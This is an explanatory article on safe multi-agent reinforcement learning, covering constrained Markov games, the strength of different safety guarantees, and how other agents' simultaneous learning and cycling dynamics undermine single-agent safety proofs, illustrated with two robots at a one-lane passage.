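# Safety guarantees when other agents in the environment are learning at the same time

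## The concepts: safe learning, games and kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by acting, observing what follows and collecting a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm, such as a limit on collisions, and much of its theory consists of proofs that a given learning method keeps to the limit. Those proofs usually assume that the world around the agent follows fixed rules. This assumption fails for a warehouse robot surrounded by other learning robots, because they keep changing their behaviour, partly in reaction to its own. Research on safe multi-agent learning is about which guarantees still hold when other agents are learning too, and which assumptions about those agents the guarantees require.

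### One agent and a cost budget

At each time step the world is in some *state* (say, the positions and speeds of everything nearby) and the agent picks an *action*. The agent then receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is the agent's rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The *discounted return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent seeks a policy with a high expected discounted return. Learning usually proceeds in episodes, in which the agent runs its current policy for a while and then uses the data to update it.

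The standard way to add safety is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe as the prevalent formalism of recent years. Each step now carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

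Here π is the policy, J(π) its expected return, $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, and d the *cost budget*, the highest expected total cost that counts as safe. A policy that meets the constraint is *feasible*. The best feasible policy may have to randomise, since mixing an action that would exceed the budget with one that would stay under it can make the expected total cost exactly d.

The budget's practical meaning depends on how the designer defines the cost. If c equals 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, then $J_c$ is essentially the discounted probability of failure, as Kushwaha and colleagues note. Discounting gives late failures little weight. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026), a method for training robot teams, avoids this problem by setting each episode's cost to the worst violation it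 reached, without discounting, so a late crash counts as much as an early one.

### Several agents, and two robots at a passage

A *constrained Markov game* is the many-agent version of a CMDP. Each agent has its own actions and policy, and the transitions, rewards and costs can depend on everyone's actions together. Formulations differ in how the costs depend on other agents' actions. In the benchmark suite *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), each agent's costs are computed from the state and its own action, although the other agents still affect its expected cost by changing the state. In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) let the cost depend directly on the joint action. They call the result a *coupled constraint*, one whose satisfaction depends on the joint behaviour of several agents. Their example is a road intersection,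 where nobody can tell whether one car's move causes a collision without knowing what the other cars do.

In a smaller example, which is enough for most purposes, two robots meet at opposite ends of a one-lane passage. Each decides whether to go or wait without seeing the other's choice. The first goes with probability p and the second with probability q. If both go, they collide and the cost is 1; otherwise the cost is 0. There is only one state and one step, so the expected cost is pq, and the budget requires pq ≤ 0.1. The robots start at p = q = 0.2, where the expected cost is 0.04, well within the budget.

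The constraint gives p ≤ 0.1/q, so how far the first robot may raise p depends on what one assumes about q. If q stays at 0.2, any p up to 0.5 is safe. If q could be anything up to 1, p must not exceed 0.1, so the starting value of 0.2, which is safe under the first assumption, is already too high.

If we average the second robot's current policy into the first robot's surroundings, the first robot faces an ordinary one-agent problem, called its *induced environment*, in which going has an expected cost of q. While q is fixed, this is a CMDP and the one-agent theory applies. When the second robot updates its policy, the expected cost of going changes even though the passage has not. This change in the induced environment over time is called *nonstationarity*, and because of it the one-agent safety proofs no longer hold. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement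 Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, name nonstationarity, together with constraints that involve several agents, as the main difficulty in guaranteeing safety when agents act separately.

### What a safety guarantee can promise

Papers in this field use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength. Most of these claims are every-policy, total-violation or every-run guarantees.

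An *every-policy guarantee* means that every policy the agent uses while learning has an expected cost within budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a single agent that does not know the dynamics of its environment. The method draws many candidate models of the dynamics and runs a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened budget in all of them. With enough candidates, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and in that case a policy that is safe in every candidate is also safe in reality. The guarantee holds for all episodes at once, with a probability that the designer can set close to 1.

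It requires the designer to know in advance a bound on how wrong the initial model can be, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. The method in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) similarly starts from a known safe policy and repeats it until the data are good enough to certify neighbouring policies.

Accidents can still happen under this constraint. Vignola and colleagues state that it limits expected accumulated cost and does not bound the cost of each individual run. In the passage, a budget of 0.1 means the designer accepts an average of up to one collision in ten meetings. The starting policies are well within that budget, but the robots still collide in one meeting out of 25 on average. Over 100 independent meetings, the chance of at least one collision is about 98 per cent.

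A *total-violation guarantee* is looser. It lets some policies exceed the budget, provided that the sum of the excesses grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. Everything turns on how one computes the sum. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) drew attention to what it calls "error cancellations": if one adds up signed differences from the budget, a very cautious episode makes up for a dangerous one. Write $J_c(\pi_k)$ for the expected cost of the policy in episode k, out of K episodes. The two sums are

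$$\text{weak: }\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\qquad\qquad \text{strong: }\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\}.$$

If the two robots alternate between p = q = 0.2 and p = q = 0.4, the expected cost alternates between 0.04 and 0.16 and averages exactly 0.1. After 100 episodes, the weak violation is zero, but the strong violation is 50 × 0.06 = 3 and keeps growing as long as the robots continue. Only the strong version is much use as a measure of safety during learning. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* with the example of a vehicle, where driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for hitting a wall in this one.

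They also proved the first strong bound for an efficient method of the most widely used type, in which the agent learns a penalty weight on cost alongside its policy. Total violation over $K$ episodes grows at most like $K^{0.93}$, so the share of episodes exceeding the budget by any fixed margin is guaranteed to tend to zero. The bound shrinks slowly, though, and halving the average violation it allows takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Methods based on linear programming already reach $K^{1/2}$, which requires only four times as many. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) pursues that rate for methods that learn a penalty weight.

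Accidents can therefore happen in two ways. Some episodes run a policy that exceeds the budget, and even the episodes counted as violation-free meet the budget only in expectation. Müller and colleagues regard the over-budget episodes as unavoidable without further assumptions, since an agent with no information about its environment cannot identify an unsafe action before trying it.

An *every-run guarantee* means that the harmful event never happens on any run, during or after training. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) ranks such hard constraints above those that hold with a stated probability and those that the method only encourages. Under this guarantee, safety is a property of the whole sequence of states, such as "the two robots are never in the passage together". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes such requirements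 in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at every moment of a run.

Setting the CMDP's budget to zero almost achieves this. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means a cost of zero with probability 1, as *AutoCost* (2023) points out. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that a positive budget is the wrong way to state a hard safety requirement, because it builds an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk into the problem definition and leaves it to be tuned like any other setting. That seems right for crashes, but in the passage example a zero budget requires pq = 0, so if the robots choose independently, one of them must never go. To let both through, they need something that links their choices, such as a signal both can see.

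Every-run guarantees also need knowledge that the agent cannot pick up by trial and error. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes the use of prior system knowledge in its definition of the field. The usual device is a *shield*, a run-time filter that blocks actions that could lead to a safety violation. The knowledge has to cover later consequences as well as immediate ones. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) notes that there can be states that break no rule but from which no joint policy can stay safe indefinitely. For example, two robots may be rolling towards each other too fast to brake in time.

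Experiments without safety violations do not establish any of these guarantees. In simulations by Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, three agents with a safety layer that corrects their actions had no collisions in normal conditions, across 8,000 episodes and ten repetitions. They still state that their recommended version of the layer does not guarantee zero violations, because it loosens a constraint whenever no available action satisfies it.

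### Who the other agents are

Kushwaha and colleagues classify multi-agent problems as cooperative, competitive or mixed, according to whether the agents' rewards agree. A safety proof depends at least as much on who chose the other agents' learning rules.

In a *team*, one designer trains everybody. The robots in Zheng and colleagues' work share a reward, a cost and a budget. Their training program uses the joint state, though each robot later acts on its own observations. At the passage, the designer can set p and q together, for instance to 0.3 each, which gives an expected cost of 0.09. The designer never has to guess what the second robot will do. Most existing work on safe multi-agent learning studies teams.

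*Self-interested learners* each maximise their own reward while sharing a constraint. Cars at an intersection, for example, have different destinations but must all avoid a crash. Proofs for this setting generally assume that every agent uses a known learning method, often the same one. In work by Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, the agents have separate rewards, but one central layer corrects all their actions at once. Drivers or firms with conflicting interests might not agree to install such a layer.

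*Outsiders* are agents whose learning rule the designer neither chose nor knows, such as another company's delivery robots. A proof can use only what the designer can establish about them from outside, such as a limit on how fast they change or just the list of actions physically open to them. With only that list, q may be anything from 0 to 1, and p must stay at or below 0.1.

### Equilibria, potentials and which policy counts

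When agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them, so theorists look for a stable one instead. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. If each robot at the passage earns 1 whenever it goes, and we ignore the constraint, the only equilibrium is p = q = 1, and the robots collide every time.

Under a coupled constraint, what one agent may do depends on what the others are doing. A *generalised Nash equilibrium* is then a set of policies in which no agent gains by deviating alone to a policy that is still permitted given the others' policies. In the passage example, every pair with pq = 0.1 qualifies, from p = 1 and q = 0.1 through p = q ≈ 0.32 to p = 0.1 and q = 1. Neither robot can raise its own probability without breaking the budget, and neither gains by lowering it. All of these equilibria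 are safe in expectation, but some heavily favour one robot, and the definition provides no basis for choosing among them. It also doesn't cover how learners would reach an equilibrium or whether they would stay within budget on the way.

A game is easier to analyse when one function captures every agent's incentives. In a *potential game*, there is a function Φ of the joint policy such that, whenever one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs fixed, that agent's expected return changes by the same amount as Φ. With the rewards above, Φ = p + q. Any team with a shared reward is also a potential game, with the shared return as Φ, so *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) can place cooperative constrained learning in this class. Alatur and colleagues proved that any joint policy that maximises Φ over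 the feasible joint policies is a generalised Nash equilibrium. In the passage example, the maximum is at one of the lopsided ends, where Φ = 1.1, compared with about 0.63 for the even split.

Finally, a learning method produces a sequence of policies, and a theorem may cover only some of them. The *last iterate* is the policy in use now, and the *average iterate* is the average of all policies used so far. Many convergence proofs cover only the average, which can be within budget even when some of the policies used are not. The robots that alternate between 0.2 and 0.4 average 0.3 each, for an expected cost of 0.09, but every second policy they run is over budget. With several agents, the average can also be over budget when every policy used is within it. Suppose the robots alternate between p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and p = 0.1, q = 0.9. Each pair has an expected cost of 0.09, but the averages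 are p = q = 0.5, and two robots that adopt those averages and choose independently have an expected cost of 0.25.

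## How other learners invalidate a single-agent safety proof

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that single-agent algorithms suffice as long as the other agents have fixed policies, even randomised ones. To see where the safety proofs fail once the other agents update their policies, we have to write down the induced environment exactly.

### The induced environment

Call the agent i and write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else. The true transition rule P gives the probability of each next state s′ from the current state s and all the agents' actions. Agent i controls only its own action, so from its side the next state follows

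$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s).$$

This is the true rule averaged over the others' current policies, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) writes it in essentially the same way. Averaging a cost that depends on everyone's actions in this way gives an induced cost $c_i(s,a_i)$. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) does the same with rewards for an agent that shares a task with a partner whose behaviour is changing.

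If the others move from the joint policy $\pi_{-i}$ to $\pi'_{-i}$, the induced rule changes by

$$P'_i-P_i=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[\pi'_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)-\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\big].$$

P itself has not changed. The difference is zero only if the effects of the shift cancel out, for instance because the others moved probability between actions with the same consequences. Otherwise, each update by another agent puts agent i in a new environment. Radanovic and colleagues define the partner's *influence* as the largest change in transition probabilities per unit of change in the partner's policy, and show that it lies between 0 and 1. Zero influence is not enough for safety, though. The passage has only one state, so the second robot has no influence on transitions, but the first robot's expected cost of going still rises with q.

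While no agent updates its policy, the induced environment is still Markov, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Once agents update, the next episode may not follow the same rule as the last. An agent's expected return can then change while its own policy stays the same, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, and so can its expected cost. Papers often describe this problem as a failure of the Markov property, which is slightly too strong for this setting.

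### Where the proofs need a fixed environment

Q-learning, one of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, keeps a table Q(s, a) of the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each experience moves one entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the best entry for the next state. The convergence proof rests on the *Bellman operator*, which performs this update for the whole table at once:

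$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Applying T to any two tables reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. So T leaves exactly one table unchanged, and applying T repeatedly converges to that table from any starting point. The same argument, with costs in place of rewards and the agent's own policy in place of the maximum, justifies the cost estimates that many safe methods check against the budget.

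When the others update, $P_i$ changes, T changes with it, and the fixed table moves. Suppose it moves by at most Δ between applications of T. The error then obeys

$$\text{error}_{k+1}\le\gamma\,\text{error}_k+\Delta,$$

and the only guarantee left is that it eventually falls to about Δ/(1−γ), which is 100Δ for γ = 0.99. That is the favourable case, with T applied exactly. Actual Q-learning works from random samples, and the usual convergence proof requires step sizes that shrink towards zero so that the noise averages out. Shrinking steps also make the table slower and slower to respond to agents that keep changing.

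In *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020), each traffic signal learns its own table in this way, and the paper acknowledges that the single-agent convergence properties no longer hold. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly states that learners that ignore one another's learning may fail to converge except in a few special settings, although they may perform satisfactorily in practice.

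The proof behind a *confidence set*, a range of models that very probably includes the true one, fails in a more misleading way. Suppose the first robot has watched the second in 1,000 meetings while q was 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.16 to 0.24 around an estimate of 0.2. The second robot then changes q to 0.5. After another 1,000 meetings, the pooled estimate is about 0.35, with an interval of 0.32 to 0.38. The interval has narrowed but contains neither the old q nor the current one. The every-policy guarantee of Vignola and colleagues similarly requires at least one of their candidate models to be close to the dynamics the agent will meet next.

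*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) keeps this step valid by restricting the game. Its two competing players move through separate state spaces, and each player's transitions depend only on its own state and action, so an opponent's learning cannot corrupt the transition counts. The players share a safety budget, to which each contributes a separate amount. Ding and colleagues prove that total violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. However, this is the weak kind of total, because they sum the signed differences before discarding a negative result. The theorem also does not cover the robots at the passage, because a collision cannot be split into a separate contribution from each robot.

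*Constrained policy optimisation*, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every policy close to the budget during learning. Each update picks the most promising policy inside a *trust region*, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update, provided that its estimated cost is within budget. Kushwaha and colleagues reproduce the guarantee for the new policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

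Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one, compared with following the old policy throughout. Even for a single agent, the permitted excess can be large. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it is 1,400ε.

The proof compares the agent's old and new policies in the same environment. It uses the size of the agent's policy change to bound how much the states it visits can shift. If other agents update in the same round, the visited states also shift for a second reason that the bound doesn't cover. The cost estimates are out of date too, because they come from data on how the other agents behaved before the round. A multi-agent version of the bound has to account for all the agents' policy changes together.

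Safe sets computed from a learned model have a similar weakness. A *safe set* is a set of states in which the agent always has some action that keeps it inside the set. One way to compute it is to start with all states that break no rule, delete those from which no action is certain to keep the agent in the set, and repeat until no more states drop out. If the model is wrong, the result can include unsafe states. Suppose a robot has learned that an oncoming robot brakes at five metres, and its safe set includes positions that are safe only because of that braking. If the oncoming robot later learns to brake at three metres, some of those positions stop being safe, even though the first robot's model of motors and friction is as accurate as before.

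An agent can avoid this by learning the true rule instead of the induced one. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues built a safety layer containing a network that estimates how all the agents' actions affect each constraint, and they trained the network on data from randomly chosen actions. A change in an agent's policy does not by itself make such a model wrong, although it may lead the agents into states that the data covered poorly. But to use the model, an agent must know what the others are about to do or guard against everything they could do. Their central layer has this information because it sets all the actions, but an agent that chooses only its own actions does not.

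### How far a small shift can move the cost

The damage from a given amount of learning by the other agents has a simple upper limit. Suppose agent i's policy stays fixed, the cost of each step lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, and the others' joint policy shifts by a *total variation* of at most e in every state, meaning that the probability of any set of joint actions changes by at most e. The discounted cost of a run lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, both before and after the shift.

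Begin with a single step: the others use their new policies once and then return to the old ones. Whatever actions they pick, the expected cost of that step and everything after it lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a probability of e from one set of actions to another can therefore change the expectation by at most e times that range. If the others keep their new policies, the same change can occur at each later step, discounted by γ each time. Writing D for the largest change in expected discounted cost from any starting state, we get

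$$D\;\le\;\frac{e\,C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad D\;\le\;\frac{e\,C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound is e/(1−γ) times the possible range. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, it is $100\,C_{\max}$, which is the whole range, so it rules out nothing. With γ = 0.9 and the same e, it is $C_{\max}$, a tenth of the range. When several agents choose independently, their shifts can add up, so ten robots that each shift by 0.001 can together produce an e of 0.01.

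This is a worst-case bound. The actual change depends mainly on whether the agent can recover from what the others do. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the others, who used to avoid some harmful action, now take it with probability 0.01 at each step. If the action costs $C_{\max}$ once and everything then returns to normal, expected discounted cost rises by only $C_{\max}$, a hundredth of the range. If it causes permanent damage, so that every later step also costs $C_{\max}$, the rise is about $50\,C_{\max}$. The bound therefore overestimates the rise by a factor of 100 in the first case and only about 2 in the second.

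A designer can use the bound by tightening the budget from d to d − D before learning starts, but this works only for very small shifts. With γ = 0.9, a maximum cost of 1 and a budget of 0.1, a shift of e = 0.001 uses up the entire budget. Proofs for slowly changing agents need finer arguments and usually set a limit, the *variation budget*, on the total change over the learning period.

### Two safe updates that break the budget together

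Suppose each robot at the passage knows the other's current policy perfectly and raises its probability from 0.2 to the highest value that is safe if the other doesn't change its policy. That value is 0.5 for both robots. But because both make the change, the expected cost becomes 0.25, or one collision in every four meetings.

Neither robot made an estimation error or took an exploratory risk. The new cost breaks down as

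$$0.25=0.04+0.06+0.06+0.09.$$

The first term is the original cost. Each 0.06 is the increase that one robot causes if the other stays at 0.2, and the 0.09 arises because both have moved. The unused part of the budget was 0.06, and each robot used all of it. If each were allowed only half of it, each could still go up to 0.35. If both did, the expected cost would be 0.1225, which is still over budget because the two increases interact.

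Smaller updates reduce the excess but don't eliminate it. If each robot can move by at most 0.05 per update, both go from 0.2 to 0.25 and then to 0.30, where the cost is 0.09. Each then finds that it can go up to 0.333, and when both do, the cost rises to 0.111. At the next update, each finds that it must return to 0.30, and the robots may keep alternating between these two values indefinitely.

The single-agent theory becomes valid again if the agents take turns learning. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) explains that in the turn-based method of Alatur and colleagues, all the other agents keep their policies fixed while one updates, so that agent has an ordinary CMDP to solve. If the first robot moves to 0.5, the second must then stay at 0.2, and the cost is exactly 0.1. But the order of turns determines which robot gets the unused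 budget, and the agents need a way to keep to that order.

Jordan and colleagues also designed a method that doesn't require agents to take turns, for potential games in which all agents observe the same cost. Each agent takes small steps to improve its own reward while its estimate of the joint cost is below a tightened limit, and otherwise takes steps to reduce the cost. If the agents start from a policy strictly within budget and further technical conditions hold, at least one of the joint policies along the way is an approximate constrained equilibrium (in expectation, if the agents learn from samples). This is much weaker than a guarantee that covers every policy. The proof also requires all agents to run the same algorithm, so it would not cover a robot with another company's software. Jordan and colleagues concede that this requirement may count as "implicit coordination".

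### Drift that the agent causes itself

The second robot's probability q may change independently of the first robot, or because of what the first robot does. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call these cases passive and active nonstationarity, and call a mixture "hybrid". They developed the distinction for a single agent in a changing world, but it also applies to other learners. If the second robot's owner schedules more deliveries in December, q rises whatever the first robot does, and the drift is *exogenous*. If the second robot learns that the first usually waits and so goes more often, the drift is *self-caused*. Radanovic and colleagues give the example of drivers who change their behaviour as they get used to a car's autopilot. An autopilot that does not allow for this could perform much worse than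 expected and even create hazards.

Fresh data can help against exogenous drift. The first robot can give more weight to recent meetings, or forecast the December rise from earlier years. This works only if the drift is slow or has some pattern. Chandak and colleagues note that when changes are arbitrary, the agent may be unable to predict them usefully, even if it plays no part in causing them.

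With self-caused drift, the data may not show whether a new policy is safe. Suppose the first robot has held p at 0.2 for a million meetings, has estimated q almost exactly at 0.2, and must now determine whether p = 0.5 would be safe. If the second robot does not respond to the first, q stays at 0.2 and the cost will be 0.1. If it gives way to assertive traffic, q might fall to 0.1, for a cost of 0.05. If it imitates the robots it meets, q will rise to 0.5 and the cost to 0.25. All three versions of the second robot behave identically while p is 0.2, so another million meetings at that setting would not distinguish them. The first robot can find out by experiment how q responds to p only if it changes p, and with the imitator that experiment itself exceeds the budget.

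Methods that only track the current environment can make matters worse. Chandak and colleagues describe a robot whose daily return is 8 if it walks while doing its task and 10 if it runs, but running wears out the motors and lowers all later returns. A tracking method models this decline as if it had outside causes. Running still gives a higher return than walking on any given day, so the method chooses it every day and adds to the wear. If each run lowers later returns by 1 per cent, then after 23 runs the robot's daily return from running is lower than it would have been had the robot walked from the start.

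Their method estimates the response as well as the drift. It first estimates what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode, then how that policy's returns would have changed from one episode to the next if the robot had been using it. The second step is necessary because a robot's walking performance also declines when it mostly runs, and a simple forecast would predict the same decline for a robot that only walks.

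To do this, the method needs the environment to keep changing according to the same rules. For other learners, that roughly means they may change their policies but not their learning rules. The method also needs past data in which every action the candidate policy might take was reasonably likely. In the passage example, a robot that had always waited would have no basis for predicting what happens when it goes.

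### Experiments with independent safe learners

Few experiments measure how often agents break a safety constraint when each learns separately. Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on three cooperative tasks. In a four-by-four grid, the agents sought short routes to a target and incurred a penalty of 1 whenever they entered the same square. In a coin game, they were penalised for collecting a coin of the wrong colour, and in a navigation task, for colliding. Each independent learner kept its own estimates of future penalties and its own weight on them. For comparison, Diddigi and colleagues trained a single learner that controlled both agents, and a hybrid that estimated penalties centrally but gave each agent its own policy.

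| Task | Budget | Independent learners | One joint learner | Central estimates, separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.1 | 0.127 | 0.092 | 0.064 |
| Coin game | 0.2 | 0.211 | 0.110 | 0.208 |
| Navigation | 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.132 |

The independent learners' expected penalty ended up 27 per cent over budget in the grid and about 5 per cent over in the coin game, but well within budget in the navigation task. When Diddigi and colleagues raised the grid budget to 0.3, the independent learners met it with an expected penalty of 0.221.

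These results do not show that simultaneous learning caused the violations. The version with central estimates also exceeded the budget in two of the three tasks, and the navigation figures come from a single training run. The results also cover only the final policies. In the navigation task, the expected penalty fell during training, so the earlier policies were more dangerous, but nobody added up the violations that occurred during training.

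*Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (2022) comes closer to isolating the effect of a second learner, but it measures reward, not safety. In its simulated network, an agent learning to forward data packets earned less reward, and its reward fluctuated more, when an agent at another node was also learning than when that agent already had the best route. Some of the lost reward may therefore have come from the partner's lower competence rather than its changing behaviour.

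## Learning dynamics that cycle instead of settling

In many games, the agents' policies never stop changing, even when every agent follows a sensible learning rule. If the policies did settle, each agent would face a fixed CMDP from then on and the one-agent proofs would apply, so the changing induced environment would be only a temporary problem.

### Two learners following gradients

In the simplest example, each of two learners controls one number. The first picks x and receives the payoff xy. The second picks y and receives −xy. One learner's gain is always the other's loss, which makes this a *zero-sum game*, and its only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The first learner's payoff rises with x at the rate y, and the second's rises with y at the rate −x. If both follow these gradients with step size η, then

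$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta\,y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k-\eta\,x_k .$$

When we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_k^2+y_k^2).$$

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √1.01 and turns the pair (x, y) about 5.7 degrees around the equilibrium, so a full turn takes about 63 steps. After 100 steps, the pair is about 1.64 times as far from the equilibrium as when it started, although each learner always moved in the direction that would raise its payoff if the other stayed put.

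Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, the learners need 1,000 steps to travel as far round, and they end up 1.05 times as far from the equilibrium as they started. In the limit of continuous time, the rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the learners stay on a circle and never get closer to the equilibrium. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) analyse this continuous version for games of the same form in which each player controls several numbers, in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*.

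The averages behave much better. In continuous time y is the rate of change of x, so the average of y up to time T is (x(T) − x(0))/T. This tends to zero because x never leaves the circle. The average strategies therefore approach the equilibrium while the strategies in use stay as far from it as ever. (A policy and a learned price on cost oppose each other in a similar way, which is why such prices can oscillate.)

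### Learners that keep returning to their starting point

Cycling persists under less crude learning rules than this one, although real policies are probabilities and so can't spiral outwards forever. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves this for a large family of methods called *follow the regularised leader*. Each player keeps a score for every action, which is the total payoff it would have earned so far against the others' actual behaviour. The player then uses the policy with the highest expected score after subtracting a penalty, the *regulariser*, which discourages it from putting all its probability on one action. One common penalty gives *multiplicative weights*, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

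The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an *interior* equilibrium, where both players use all their actions with positive probability. If both players learn in continuous time, then from almost every starting point their policies return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often, a property called *Poincaré recurrence*.

The proof tracks the differences between the scores of each player's actions. These differences change at a rate that depends on the other player's policy and not on the player's own. A set of starting points can therefore change shape during learning, but its volume stays the same, so it can't shrink onto an equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues also found a quantity that stays constant during learning and keeps the score differences bounded. Poincaré showed in 1890 that a flow that preserves volume inside a bounded region has to return near its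 starting point.

Suppose an inspection robot and a delivery robot in a warehouse each choose between a left and a right aisle. The inspection robot earns 1 if they pick the same aisle and loses 1 otherwise, and the delivery robot's payoffs are the reverse. Let p and q be their respective probabilities of choosing left. The only equilibrium is p = q = 0.5. Under multiplicative weights in continuous time, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. If the robots start at p = q = 0.2, the product stays at 0.0256, and p swings between about 0.12 and 0.88 for as long as they keep learning.

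Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that recurrence also occurs when the two players use different regularisers, and in networks of players who each play zero-sum games against their neighbours. If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually stop using actions that appear in no equilibrium and generally cycle among the rest. They settle only when the game has a single equilibrium in which each player uses just one action.

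These learners perform very well by the usual measure, average external regret, which is the shortfall per unit of time against the best fixed policy. This average is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, whatever the other player does. Low regret is therefore not evidence that the learners are settling.

Outside zero-sum games, long-run behaviour can be chaotic, which is worse than a cycle. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) points to chaotic learning in games with only two players and three actions each. It rules out chaos for continuous-time learning with suitably smooth regularisers when every player has two actions and at most one other player affects its payoffs. Two robots that each choose whether to go or wait at a passage meet this condition, but they no longer meet it if a third robot can block either of them.

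### Fixed step sizes

Computers learn in discrete steps, and Cheung proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that even small steps don't reproduce the continuous behaviour. If the game has an interior equilibrium and the players don't start at one, multiplicative weights with any constant step size drifts towards the boundary of the policy space. For any positive threshold, there is a time after which at least one action always has a probability below it.

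The reason is the same as for the outward spiral. Cheung tracks a quantity that stays constant in continuous time and shows that each discrete step raises it by an amount that depends on how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ, and these increases never cancel out. In the aisle example, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) shrinks at every step and tends to zero. A smaller step size slows this but does not prevent it.

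Some actions that become rare don't stay rare. For two-player zero-sum games whose unique equilibrium is interior, Cheung proves that with small enough steps, at least two action probabilities fall towards zero and recover to above some fixed level infinitely often. A robot that estimates q from recent meetings may therefore see almost no left turns for a long stretch and become very confident that q is tiny before q rises again.

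A constant step size also weakens the known guarantees for average policies. A designer who knows in advance that learning will last T rounds can choose a step size that brings the average policies within a constant multiple of 1/√T of an equilibrium. If the step size is constant and learning never ends, the standard analysis bounds the average regret only by a multiple of the step size.

### Whether any rule could always reach an equilibrium

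*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a certain sense, no method can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorem covers all *dynamics*, meaning any continuous rule without randomness or memory that maps the current joint policy to the next one. The rule may use every player's payoffs, so the theorem applies even to a central planner.

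Milionis and colleagues define convergence using *chain recurrent* points. A joint policy is chain recurrent if the dynamics can start from it and return to it with occasional nudges, however small the nudges are required to be. Every dynamics ends up at its chain recurrent points, so they call a dynamics convergent when these points are exactly the Nash equilibria. They give a two-player game with three actions each for which no dynamics meets this condition.

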